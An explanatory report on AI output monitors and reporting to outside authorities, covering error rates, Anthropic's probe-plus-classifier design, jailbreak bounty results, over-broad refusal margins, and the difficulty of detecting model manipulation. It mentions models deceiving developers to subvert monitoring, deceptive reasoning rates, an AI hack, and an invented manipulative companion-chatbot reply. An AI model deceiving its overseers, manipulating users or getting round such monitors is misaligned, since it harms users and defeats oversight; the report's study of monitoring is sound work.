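# AI Output Monitors That Report to Outside Authorities: Error Rates and Incentives

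## What an output monitor is, and what it means for one to report outside the company

An output monitor is an automated system that examines exchanges between an AI model and its users while the model is in use, and flags some of them as dangerous, manipulative or otherwise prohibited. A flag is only a suspicion, because no person has looked at the exchange yet. The company that offers the model to users (the deployer) runs the monitor and decides what happens to each flag. A report is information about a flagged case or incident that the deployer sends to an outside authority. A referral is a report to the police about a particular user.

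Deployers use monitors to enforce their own rules, but governments increasingly want to know about the dangers companies find. California requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents to a state office. A Canadian bill covering chatbots is still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, as MediaPolicy.ca reported in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). In Washington, three House members have outlined a law that would require leading AI laboratories to report incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "Reporting" means quite different things in these schemes.

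### One flagged exchange

Suppose a chatbot user spends an evening complaining about a former manager. The user then asks what time the office car park empties, and later how long police usually take to reach that part of town. None of the messages is alarming alone, but together they might be.

Deployers run several kinds of monitor over such a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories, and it usually gives each item a score. A reasoning model can work through a whole conversation and compare it with a written policy. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and a blocklist is a list of forbidden items. Hash-matching and blocklists find only what someone has already catalogued,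 so they would not catch the question about the car park. Some monitors work fast enough to act during the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

If the score passes a threshold the deployer has set, the monitor flags the exchange. The deployer can then block the reply, send the exchange to a human reviewer, or do nothing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after a flag. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case up for closer review. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Most enforcement stays between the company and the user.

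Staff investigate a smaller set of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, more deeply and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The company calls its criteria flexible, because a user may be dangerous without stating a target, a means and a time. In the case of the car park user, for example, the reviewer has a grievance, a place and an odd question about the police, and must decide whether they add up to a credible risk.

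In that account, OpenAI explains how flags are handled but gives no error rates for its monitors and no count of the cases it refers.

### What the user meant and what the model did

A flag can concern user conduct or model conduct. User conduct here means what a person seems to intend, such as an attack on a former manager. Model conduct means what the AI system itself did, such as giving dangerous help, manipulating a user or deceiving its own developer.

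A model can do harm when the user has done nothing wrong, and the user may be the victim. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to prevent their systems from encouraging emotional dependency and from deceiving people about whether they are talking to an AI, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault in *Bill C-34* (2026). There may also be no outside user, as when a model misbehaves during work inside the company that built it.

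California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, deals mainly with models. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Three require that harm has already happened, for instance that a developer has lost control of a model and someone has died or been injured. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

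Plenty of troubling model conduct falls outside that list, so conduct can be serious without being legally reportable. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack by an OpenAI model. OpenAI has also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models, according to CBS News in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

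One exchange can raise concerns about both the user and the model. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, for example, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026). It still helps to separate the two concerns, because the company's position differs. If it refers a user to the police, a mistake mostly harms that user, whereas reporting its own model gives the authorities evidence of a fault in its product. A company might therefore be quite willing to report users but slow to report its own model.

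### Four kinds of reporting

A referral concerns one user and goes to the police. US federal privacy law already lets a provider disclose communications in an emergency if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, points out that this legally allows AI companies to report threats to the authorities but does not clearly require them to.

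An incident report concerns an event, and this kind of reporting is much older than chatbots. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares it with the systems that collect reports of medical complications and equipment failures, and notes that reporting is usually mandatory for businesses and voluntary for the public. Some systems, such as NASA's for aviation safety problems, keep reports confidential to encourage people to come forward. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, an incident report under SB 53 must include four items, none of which is a user's name: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

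Periodic totals cover many cases at once and identify nobody. Bill C-34 would require operators to describe their procedures for alerting police to serious risks and to disclose how often they alert them, as McCarthy Tétrault explains. The public would learn how a company behaves, but the disclosure rule wouldn't compel any particular referral, and an operator that made none could comply by reporting zero. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, must produce an anonymized yearly summary for the legislature and the governor.

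The last kind is a direct feed, which would send a monitor's flags to a regulator as they arise, before the company has decided which of them matter. This is mainly a proposal, and even the proposals tend to describe something looser than a live feed. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues for giving governments more information about how people use AI applications, including information from the analysis of system logs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) listed the inputs and direct outputs of AI systems among the things a government might monitor, but added that central government could not, or should not, collect all of this directly.

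The closest rule in force appears to be Article 14 of China's measures on generative AI. In the text held by the legal database CYRILLA, it requires providers that discover illegal content to stop it, remove it, adjust the model and report the case to the relevant authorities. The duty is broad, but it begins when the provider discovers such content, so the authorities receive cases rather than unsorted flags, which stay with the company.

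In the first three kinds of reporting, someone at the company has filtered the material. A direct feed would send the state every private conversation the monitor flagged by mistake, but it would also prevent the company from hiding an embarrassing case.

### Who receives a report, and what they can do with it

Police can question a person, seek a warrant or make an arrest, so they are the natural recipient of any report about the car park case. They are poorly placed to deal with a model that manipulates lonely people, because they do not supervise how companies build or train AI systems.

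A safety regulator has roughly the opposite strengths. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission that could audit companies, issue compliance orders and impose penalties. The commission could also publish guidance on when services should contact the police, according to *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, from the lawyers' network GALA. It might therefore shape referrals that it never sees. The American outline goes further by giving the government emergency authority to stop a dangerous model.

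Regulators do not have to rely only on what companies tell them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), European authorities can also hear from whistleblowers, members of the public, a scientific panel and firms that build on someone else's model, and they can evaluate a risky system themselves. The records from a company's own monitor may still contain the earliest evidence of a problem.

A clearing house collects reports from many companies, sorts them and passes on the ones worth pursuing. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does this in the United States for child sexual abuse material. De Mello Barreto argues for something similar in AI because a user banned by one company can move to another company's model, and the second company won't know about the ban. Bloomberg Government reported in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025)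 that several research groups have backed a national database of AI incidents. Such a database would not necessarily track individual users. A clearing house can spot patterns across companies, but it still needs police or a regulator to act on what it finds.

Whoever receives the reports must sort them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will determine how California manages AI risk for years. The amount of work this takes depends on how often the monitors and the reviewers are wrong.

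### Four measures of error

A monitor can make a mistake by flagging a harmless exchange or by missing a reportable one. In an invented example with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a monitor examines 1,000 exchanges. Twenty are reportable, meaning that someone who knew all the facts would agree that they meet the standard for a report, and the other 980 are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
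|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly reportable | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of monitored exchanges that are reportable, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of reportable exchanges that the monitor flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged exchanges that are reportable, 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

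It is easy to hear "a 5% false positive rate" and conclude that 95% of the flags are right. In the table three flags in four are wrong. The harmless exchanges outnumber the reportable ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real cases do. The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [(recall × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

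If the base rate falls from 20 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same monitor's precision drops from about 25% to about 1.6%. Its false positive and false negative rates stay the same, but there are fewer real cases to find.

A deployer can raise the threshold, which removes some of the 49 false alarms but usually loses some of the 16 real cases too. It can also add human review. Suppose reviewers correctly clear 45 of the 49 harmless exchanges but wrongly dismiss 2 of the 16 reportable ones. The company then sends out 18 reports, 14 of them correct, so the precision of its reports is 78%. Recall for the whole process falls from 80% to 70%. Reviewers cannot recover the four cases the monitor missed, because they see only the exchanges it flagged.

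Those four misses are also the hardest cases in the table to count. A company can estimate precision from its reviewers' decisions, but to estimate recall it has to search the exchanges the monitor didn't flag or wait for one of them to end in harm.

### A duty to report and a duty to search

A company with only a duty to report must pass on what it finds, but it doesn't have to look. It breaks no rule by missing the four cases in the table, and if it switched its monitor off, it would have nothing to report. A duty to search would oblige the company to look, which would make the monitor a legal requirement, and the misses might then count against the company.

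American law on child sexual abuse material treats searching and reporting separately. Online providers must report such material once they detect it, but they have no obligation to look for it. De Mello Barreto explains that the constitutional position depends on this distinction. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not private ones, but a private search can count as the government's if officials encourage it or take part in it enough. Appeals courts have upheld the reporting law because it disclaims any requirement to monitor, and one wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

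China's July 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human personalities come closer to imposing a duty to search. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers must assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and intervene when users show signs of addiction or extreme emotion. A provider could hardly do that without examining conversations.

The American arrangement protects privacy better, but de Mello Barreto also notes that if companies have to report only the problems they discover, some may choose not to look. They could move to models that run on the user's own device, or encrypt conversations so that the company can't read them. A duty to search prevents this but makes surveillance compulsory. US banks already have heavier duties, since they must keep records on their customers as well as report suspicious activity, but few people confide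 in their bank as they do in a chatbot.

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article republished by a Canadian advocacy group, argues that unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will distort how chatbot companies act as intermediaries between users and the police. This is a prediction by opponents of the bill, not yet supported by any record of chatbot reporting. The worry is still reasonable, because a company that is fined for every missed report but not for needless ones will tend to send too many.

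But a company sometimes knows about a danger before anyone else does, and a warning to the right people might prevent a death. Whether a law that compels reporting makes people safer or less safe is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how companies, users and authorities adjust to it.

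## How monitors flag dangerous output, and how often they are wrong

The error rates that companies publish for their monitors are often a small fraction of one percent. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how the monitor works and what the company counted.

One of the best-documented monitors belongs to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is named for its "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses them to generate artificial conversations, some acceptable and some not, and trains classifiers to tell the two kinds apart.

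### A cheap check on everything and a better one on a few

The first check is a probe. For every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation, Claude computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a running score for how harmful the exchange looks. One odd word can make the score jump, so the system averages the score over a stretch of text.

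The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It examines the user's messages and Claude's reply together, because a reply such as "about two hours" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The user notices nothing at this stage, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low, even though this escalates many innocent exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this step to passing a request up to a manager.

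The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds. Taken at face value, zero means an even chance that the exchange is harmful, and a negative score means that it is probably harmless. Suppose the probe gives 2, or about 88%, and the second classifier gives −4, or about 2%. The final score is −0.7, or about 33%. If the threshold were at even odds, the reply would go ahead. Had the second classifier given −1 (27%), the final score would be 0.65 (66%) and the system would stop the reply. (The scores and the threshold in this example are invented.)

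Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier make fairly different mistakes, more different than those of two separate classifiers. Using both can therefore correct some of the mistakes either would make alone, although relying on only the stronger classifier would be simpler.

Anthropic ran the two-stage system in the background of the live service for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The first stage, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The second stage marked about one in 110 of those exchanges for refusal, or 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output and added 23.7%.

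That first version had a refusal rate of 0.38%, so Anthropic describes the new one as an 87% improvement. This probably overstates the gain, because Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design in its first week on live traffic, and it refused only 0.073% of queries. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system's main advantages are its lower cost and its resistance to attack.

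*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same two-stage screening in the later model Claude Opus 5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also runs a filter that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first filter sorts by topic. It picks out conversations about biology, for example, whether or not they look suspicious.

### What the 0.05% counts

Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have come from people who wanted help with a weapon, and refusing those would have been correct. To measure the false positive rate, someone would have to review the refused queries and decide which were harmless.

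The refusal rate mixes correct and mistaken refusals:

refusal rate = (recall × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Anthropic has published the number on the left, but the three quantities on the right are unknown. The table shows what a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries, could mean. It assumes a recall of 80% and uses invented numbers of dangerous queries.

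| Dangerous queries per million | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | False positive rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 492 | 0.049% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 420 | 0.042% | 16% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.010% | 80% |

When dangerous queries are rare, the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate, overestimating it slightly if at all. But it is almost useless for estimating precision, which ranges from under 2% to 80% in the table. Precision doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how often the monitor will interrupt ordinary users, but it does matter to a police force, which would see only the 500 refusals and none of the other 999,500 queries.

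Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per query or per session, and companies publish both kinds. If every harmless query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a person who sent 100 of them would have almost a 5% chance of at least one refusal. Real refusals cluster, because some people, such as toxicologists, ask about poisons far more often than others, but the two rates can still differ by a factor of 100 even when both are correct.

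### Missed cases

Nobody knows the recall of such a monitor on live traffic, because its misses are among the conversations it passed as harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the monitor caught 80% of those, reviewers would need to read about half a million unflagged conversations, on average, to find one miss.

Companies therefore test their monitors by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its owner's behalf. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk weakness, an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions, but no attack that worked on all eight. Attackers had found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts.

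This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it does not measure recall. The testers all pursued the same eight questions, and the people a monitor most needs to catch may behave quite differently. The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the prize programme failed to completely break an intermediate version, but outside experts later succeeded.

Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and then brought it back with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is high recall, but only for one kind of attack, which Anthropic already knew about when it built the classifier.

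Researchers can also test a monitor by comparing it with a better one. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each of its own conversations just after replying. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a human should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

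The 78% is recall measured against another classifier's labels, which may themselves be wrong. If both classifiers miss the same kind of conversation, the figure does not change. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. So the older monitors had been missing a substantial amount of misuse, and their published error rates did not reflect it.

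Self-assessment's 1% flag rate is about twenty times the refusal rate of the weapons system, though the two rates count different things. Self-assessment can flag that much because its flags go to human reviewers and do not interrupt anyone.

Outsiders can check little about how often companies' monitors are wrong. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post by researchers who tested publicly available monitors, says they had no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems. Users can find out how often a monitor blocks their own harmless questions, but only the company can look for dangerous conversations that the monitor let through.

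### How Anthropic chose a high error rate for Fable 5

A company can choose almost any false positive rate for its monitor if it accepts the resulting misses. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the rate in their experiments by adjusting several classifiers until each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They then compared how many attacks got past each classifier.

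Anthropic chose a much higher rate for Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only approved organizations can use it. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

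Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified fallbacks. The figure is therefore an upper limit on unjustified disruption, not a false positive rate.

Anthropic later explained the reasoning in terms of a "safety margin". This is a band of requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones closely enough that the company blocks them anyway. In cybersecurity it sorts requests into four groups:

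- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which professionals do every day but which looks just like an attack
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign uses, such as debugging

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the first two groups. They also stop a large fraction of the third, which Anthropic does not consider very worrying, and occasionally some of the fourth. A wider margin makes it less likely that something from the first two groups gets past them. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models because Fable 5 could do more damage.

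In biology the margin covered nearly the whole subject, so whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the standard used. A nurse who asked Fable 5 about a lab result in June, for example, might have got an answer from the weaker model. The classifier would have applied its rule correctly, but it would have been wrong if the standard was whether the nurse was dangerous. Every published error rate depends on what the rule covers, and two companies with equally good classifiers could report very different rates because one wrote a broader rule.

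Outside testers of Fable 5 immediately ran into the margin. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks across its ten tests, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, evaluators reported a rate of about 35%. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56%.

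All of this is consistent with the 5% average, because most sessions have nothing to do with viruses or hacking. But few users see a rate close to that average. A novelist might use Fable 5 for months without a fallback, while a virologist might get one in nearly every session.

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology rule. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks, in which a question goes to a weaker model, fell by about 85%. Users could then ask about symptoms or lab results, but questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

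If the revised classifier catches everything the new rule covers, that 85% means at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks before August were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. By that standard, the launch classifier's precision was at most 15%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell whether the change led to more misses.

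Anthropic started so broad because Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a good classifier takes time to build. Waiting for one would have meant holding back the whole model for weeks or months. Starting broad seems sensible for blocking, because a false positive sent the user to a model that was still quite capable, whereas a false negative might have contributed to a catastrophe.

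A better classifier can reduce both misses and false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, yet the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

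In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) highlights a comparison from the launch material for Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened, and paddo notes that none of the tasks was about cybersecurity. The gap of 5.1 points is therefore an estimate of how much false positives lowered Fable's score, but a rough one, because each score has a standard error of about two points.

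These percentages were measured on Fable 5 and 5.1 and may not hold for the current model, even though Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the August biology revision among its announcements. Settings also differ between models on sale at the same time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 does not switch models for biology questions at all, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

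### From blocking to accusing

The same score shouldn't trigger both a block and a report, because a person whom a company wrongly reports may have to explain a private conversation to the police. Someone whom Fable 5 wrongly blocks, by contrast, can reword the question, accept the weaker model's answer or complain.

The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a flagged case is truly dangerous. Acting on it is worthwhile when

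*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

which means that the threshold should be

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a needless block does 1, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a needless police visit does 250 units of harm, the threshold for reporting is 20%, which is 200 times as high. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them, but any plausible choice puts the reporting threshold far above the blocking threshold. If blocking has already denied the user what they needed, a missed report does less than 1,000 units of harm, and the reporting threshold rises further.

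Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply, but only in biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models, the areas where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Referring a user to the police should require a much more reliable classifier than charging them a few cents.

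Raising the threshold to report only the highest scores would help less than it seems to, because Anthropic trained these classifiers to recognize exchanges that Claude should refuse, not people who intend to hurt someone. A higher threshold selects the most blatant requests, and some of those come from people with good reasons. The clearest case is the red-teamers, who spent 1,736 hours at Anthropic's invitation asking for help with weapons as effectively as they could. They would probably have been at the top of a list of the most suspicious accounts.

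Anthropic makes much the same point about penetration testing, which can be legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and under what authorization. A conversation may contain no evidence of either. Other information can help, and Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus models. Before reporting someone to the police, a reviewer would want to know much more about them, and collecting that information would itself intrude on their privacy.

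A monitor can flag text the user didn't write. Fable 5's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including web pages, files and search results. If the only consequence is a fallback, the user starts again without that text. But if the flag leads to a report, the report could attribute someone else's words to the user.

The subjects also differ. The best published figures concern weapons and hacking, but the user who asked when the office car park empties mentioned neither. A monitor's rate of refusing one in 2,000 queries about weapons does not measure how well a company can recognize a threat against a former manager. A model can also manipulate its user without mentioning a forbidden subject.

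Another advantage of blocking is that users notice wrong blocks and complain about them. Anthropic asks for these complaints because they help it narrow the safeguards. It also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But users can complain only if they know a safeguard has affected them. At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction on advanced AI development that weakened the model's answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics objected to the secrecy far more strongly than one would expect for so small a share. By the autumn, Anthropic's help page listed such requests among those that fall back visibly.

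A person referred to the police may likewise not know about it until an officer calls. If the monitor was wrong, the company will not learn this unless the police tell it what they found.

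## Why manipulation and deception by a model are harder to flag

A rater can usually recognize a recipe for nerve gas by comparing the text with a list of forbidden chemicals and steps, because the recipe is dangerous whoever reads it. But "I'm always here for you" could be kind or manipulative, and a rater can't tell which by rereading it.

People also disagree about weapons labels, but Anthropic could correct many of Fable 5's needless biology flags by writing a more detailed rule, because the conversations contained most of the facts the rule depended on. A more detailed rule about manipulation often depends on facts that are not in the conversation.

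The text of a reply often doesn't show the aim behind it. A company may have told its chatbot to keep people talking, the model may have learned in training that flattery earns good ratings, or the reply may just be friendly. The user's state matters too, because a remark that most people would shrug off can hurt someone in a crisis. A warm reply is strong evidence of manipulation only if it is part of a pattern, such as six months of the same reply whenever the user mentions seeing friends. OpenAI calls recognizing risk that emerges only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", and its current work on the problem covers only self-harm and harm to others.

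### One reply under three definitions

Suppose a woman who talks to a companion chatbot most evenings says she may skip her sister's birthday dinner. She has had a bad week, and her sister can be critical. The chatbot replies that it would miss her if she went, that her sister has never really listened to her, and that she should do whatever feels right. She stays at home. (The exchange is invented.)

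Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation by how it works. It is influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the person can examine. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, separate the harm of the attempt from the harm of the outcome. To find attempts, they look for eight cues:

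- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning people
- making users doubt their environment
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

"I would miss you" could be an appeal to guilt, and the remark about the sister could be maligning. A rater who accepts either reading would count the reply as manipulative, even if the woman had gone to the dinner. Another rater might see no manipulation because the reply's last sentence leaves the choice to her.

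*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the researchers rate the *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Validating a questionable belief is moderate, for example, and confirming a delusion is severe. The remark about the sister is therefore moderate if it is questionable, but it may be no distortion if it is true. A monitor that knows the sister only through the transcript may not be able to tell which.

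Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is a legal ban, and its definition is much narrower. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, dates the ban from February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, set out four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
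2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended the manipulation, for instance if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. However, the ban does not cover "incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can examine a particular person's case when the manipulation is highly personalized.

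One missed dinner is not significant harm, so the chatbot's reply almost certainly does not breach Article 5. The answer might change if similar replies over a year led the woman to give up her family and become seriously ill. The European Commission's two examples of companion apps show how much depends on the outcome. One app uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, which is the kind of harm the ban covers. The other also has a human-like design that makes users more engaged, but it falls outside the ban because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A transcript of a single evening might look the same from either app.

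The same reply could be manipulative, moderately distorting or legal under different definitions, so the rate a company published would depend on which definition it chose.

### What the published figures measure

Some published figures estimate how common a behaviour is, and others estimate how well a monitor detects it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of emotional attachment. AEI, an American think tank, reported figures on deception from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.

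| Source | How common the behaviour is | How well the monitor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Manipulative cues in 8.8% of replies from a model with a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when also told to use such cues | Clear examples: precision 92.8%, recall 93.8%. Hard examples: accuracy 57.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations | Over 95% of ratings within one level of a human's |
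| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages | No precision or recall given |
| AEI, on GPT-5-thinking | Deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of responses | Precision 81%, recall 84% |

Akbulut and colleagues' monitor was a language model prompted to look for the eight cues. Two to five outside academics supplied the correct labels for the clear examples. The hard examples were up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the monitor had flagged, and two people labelled each one. The monitor was right 57.3% of the time on the hard examples, compared with 50% for random guessing.

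The hard set contained no obviously innocent replies, so it understates how accurate the monitor would be on ordinary traffic. But an authority would receive only flagged replies, which probably resemble the hard set more than they resemble ordinary traffic.

Even the results on clear examples would look worse in live use. If the published figures pool all eight cues, they imply that about 39% of the examples contained a cue and that the monitor wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the rest. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, precision would fall from 93% to about 2% at the same error rates.

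Raters can agree about manipulation when they have a source to check it against. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) introduces a collection of conversations labelled by type of information manipulation, with a detailed list of categories and source evidence for each case. On a sample of 100, human labels matched the collection's labels 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.819 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A rater can check whether someone left out a fact that appears in the source, but has no source to check whether "I would miss you" was meant to cause guilt.

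Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another less often, 71–77% of the time. They only had to say whether a reply was desirable. If each clinician approved of half the replies, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54. A monitor that perfectly reproduced one clinician's judgments would therefore still seem wrong to another about a quarter of the time.

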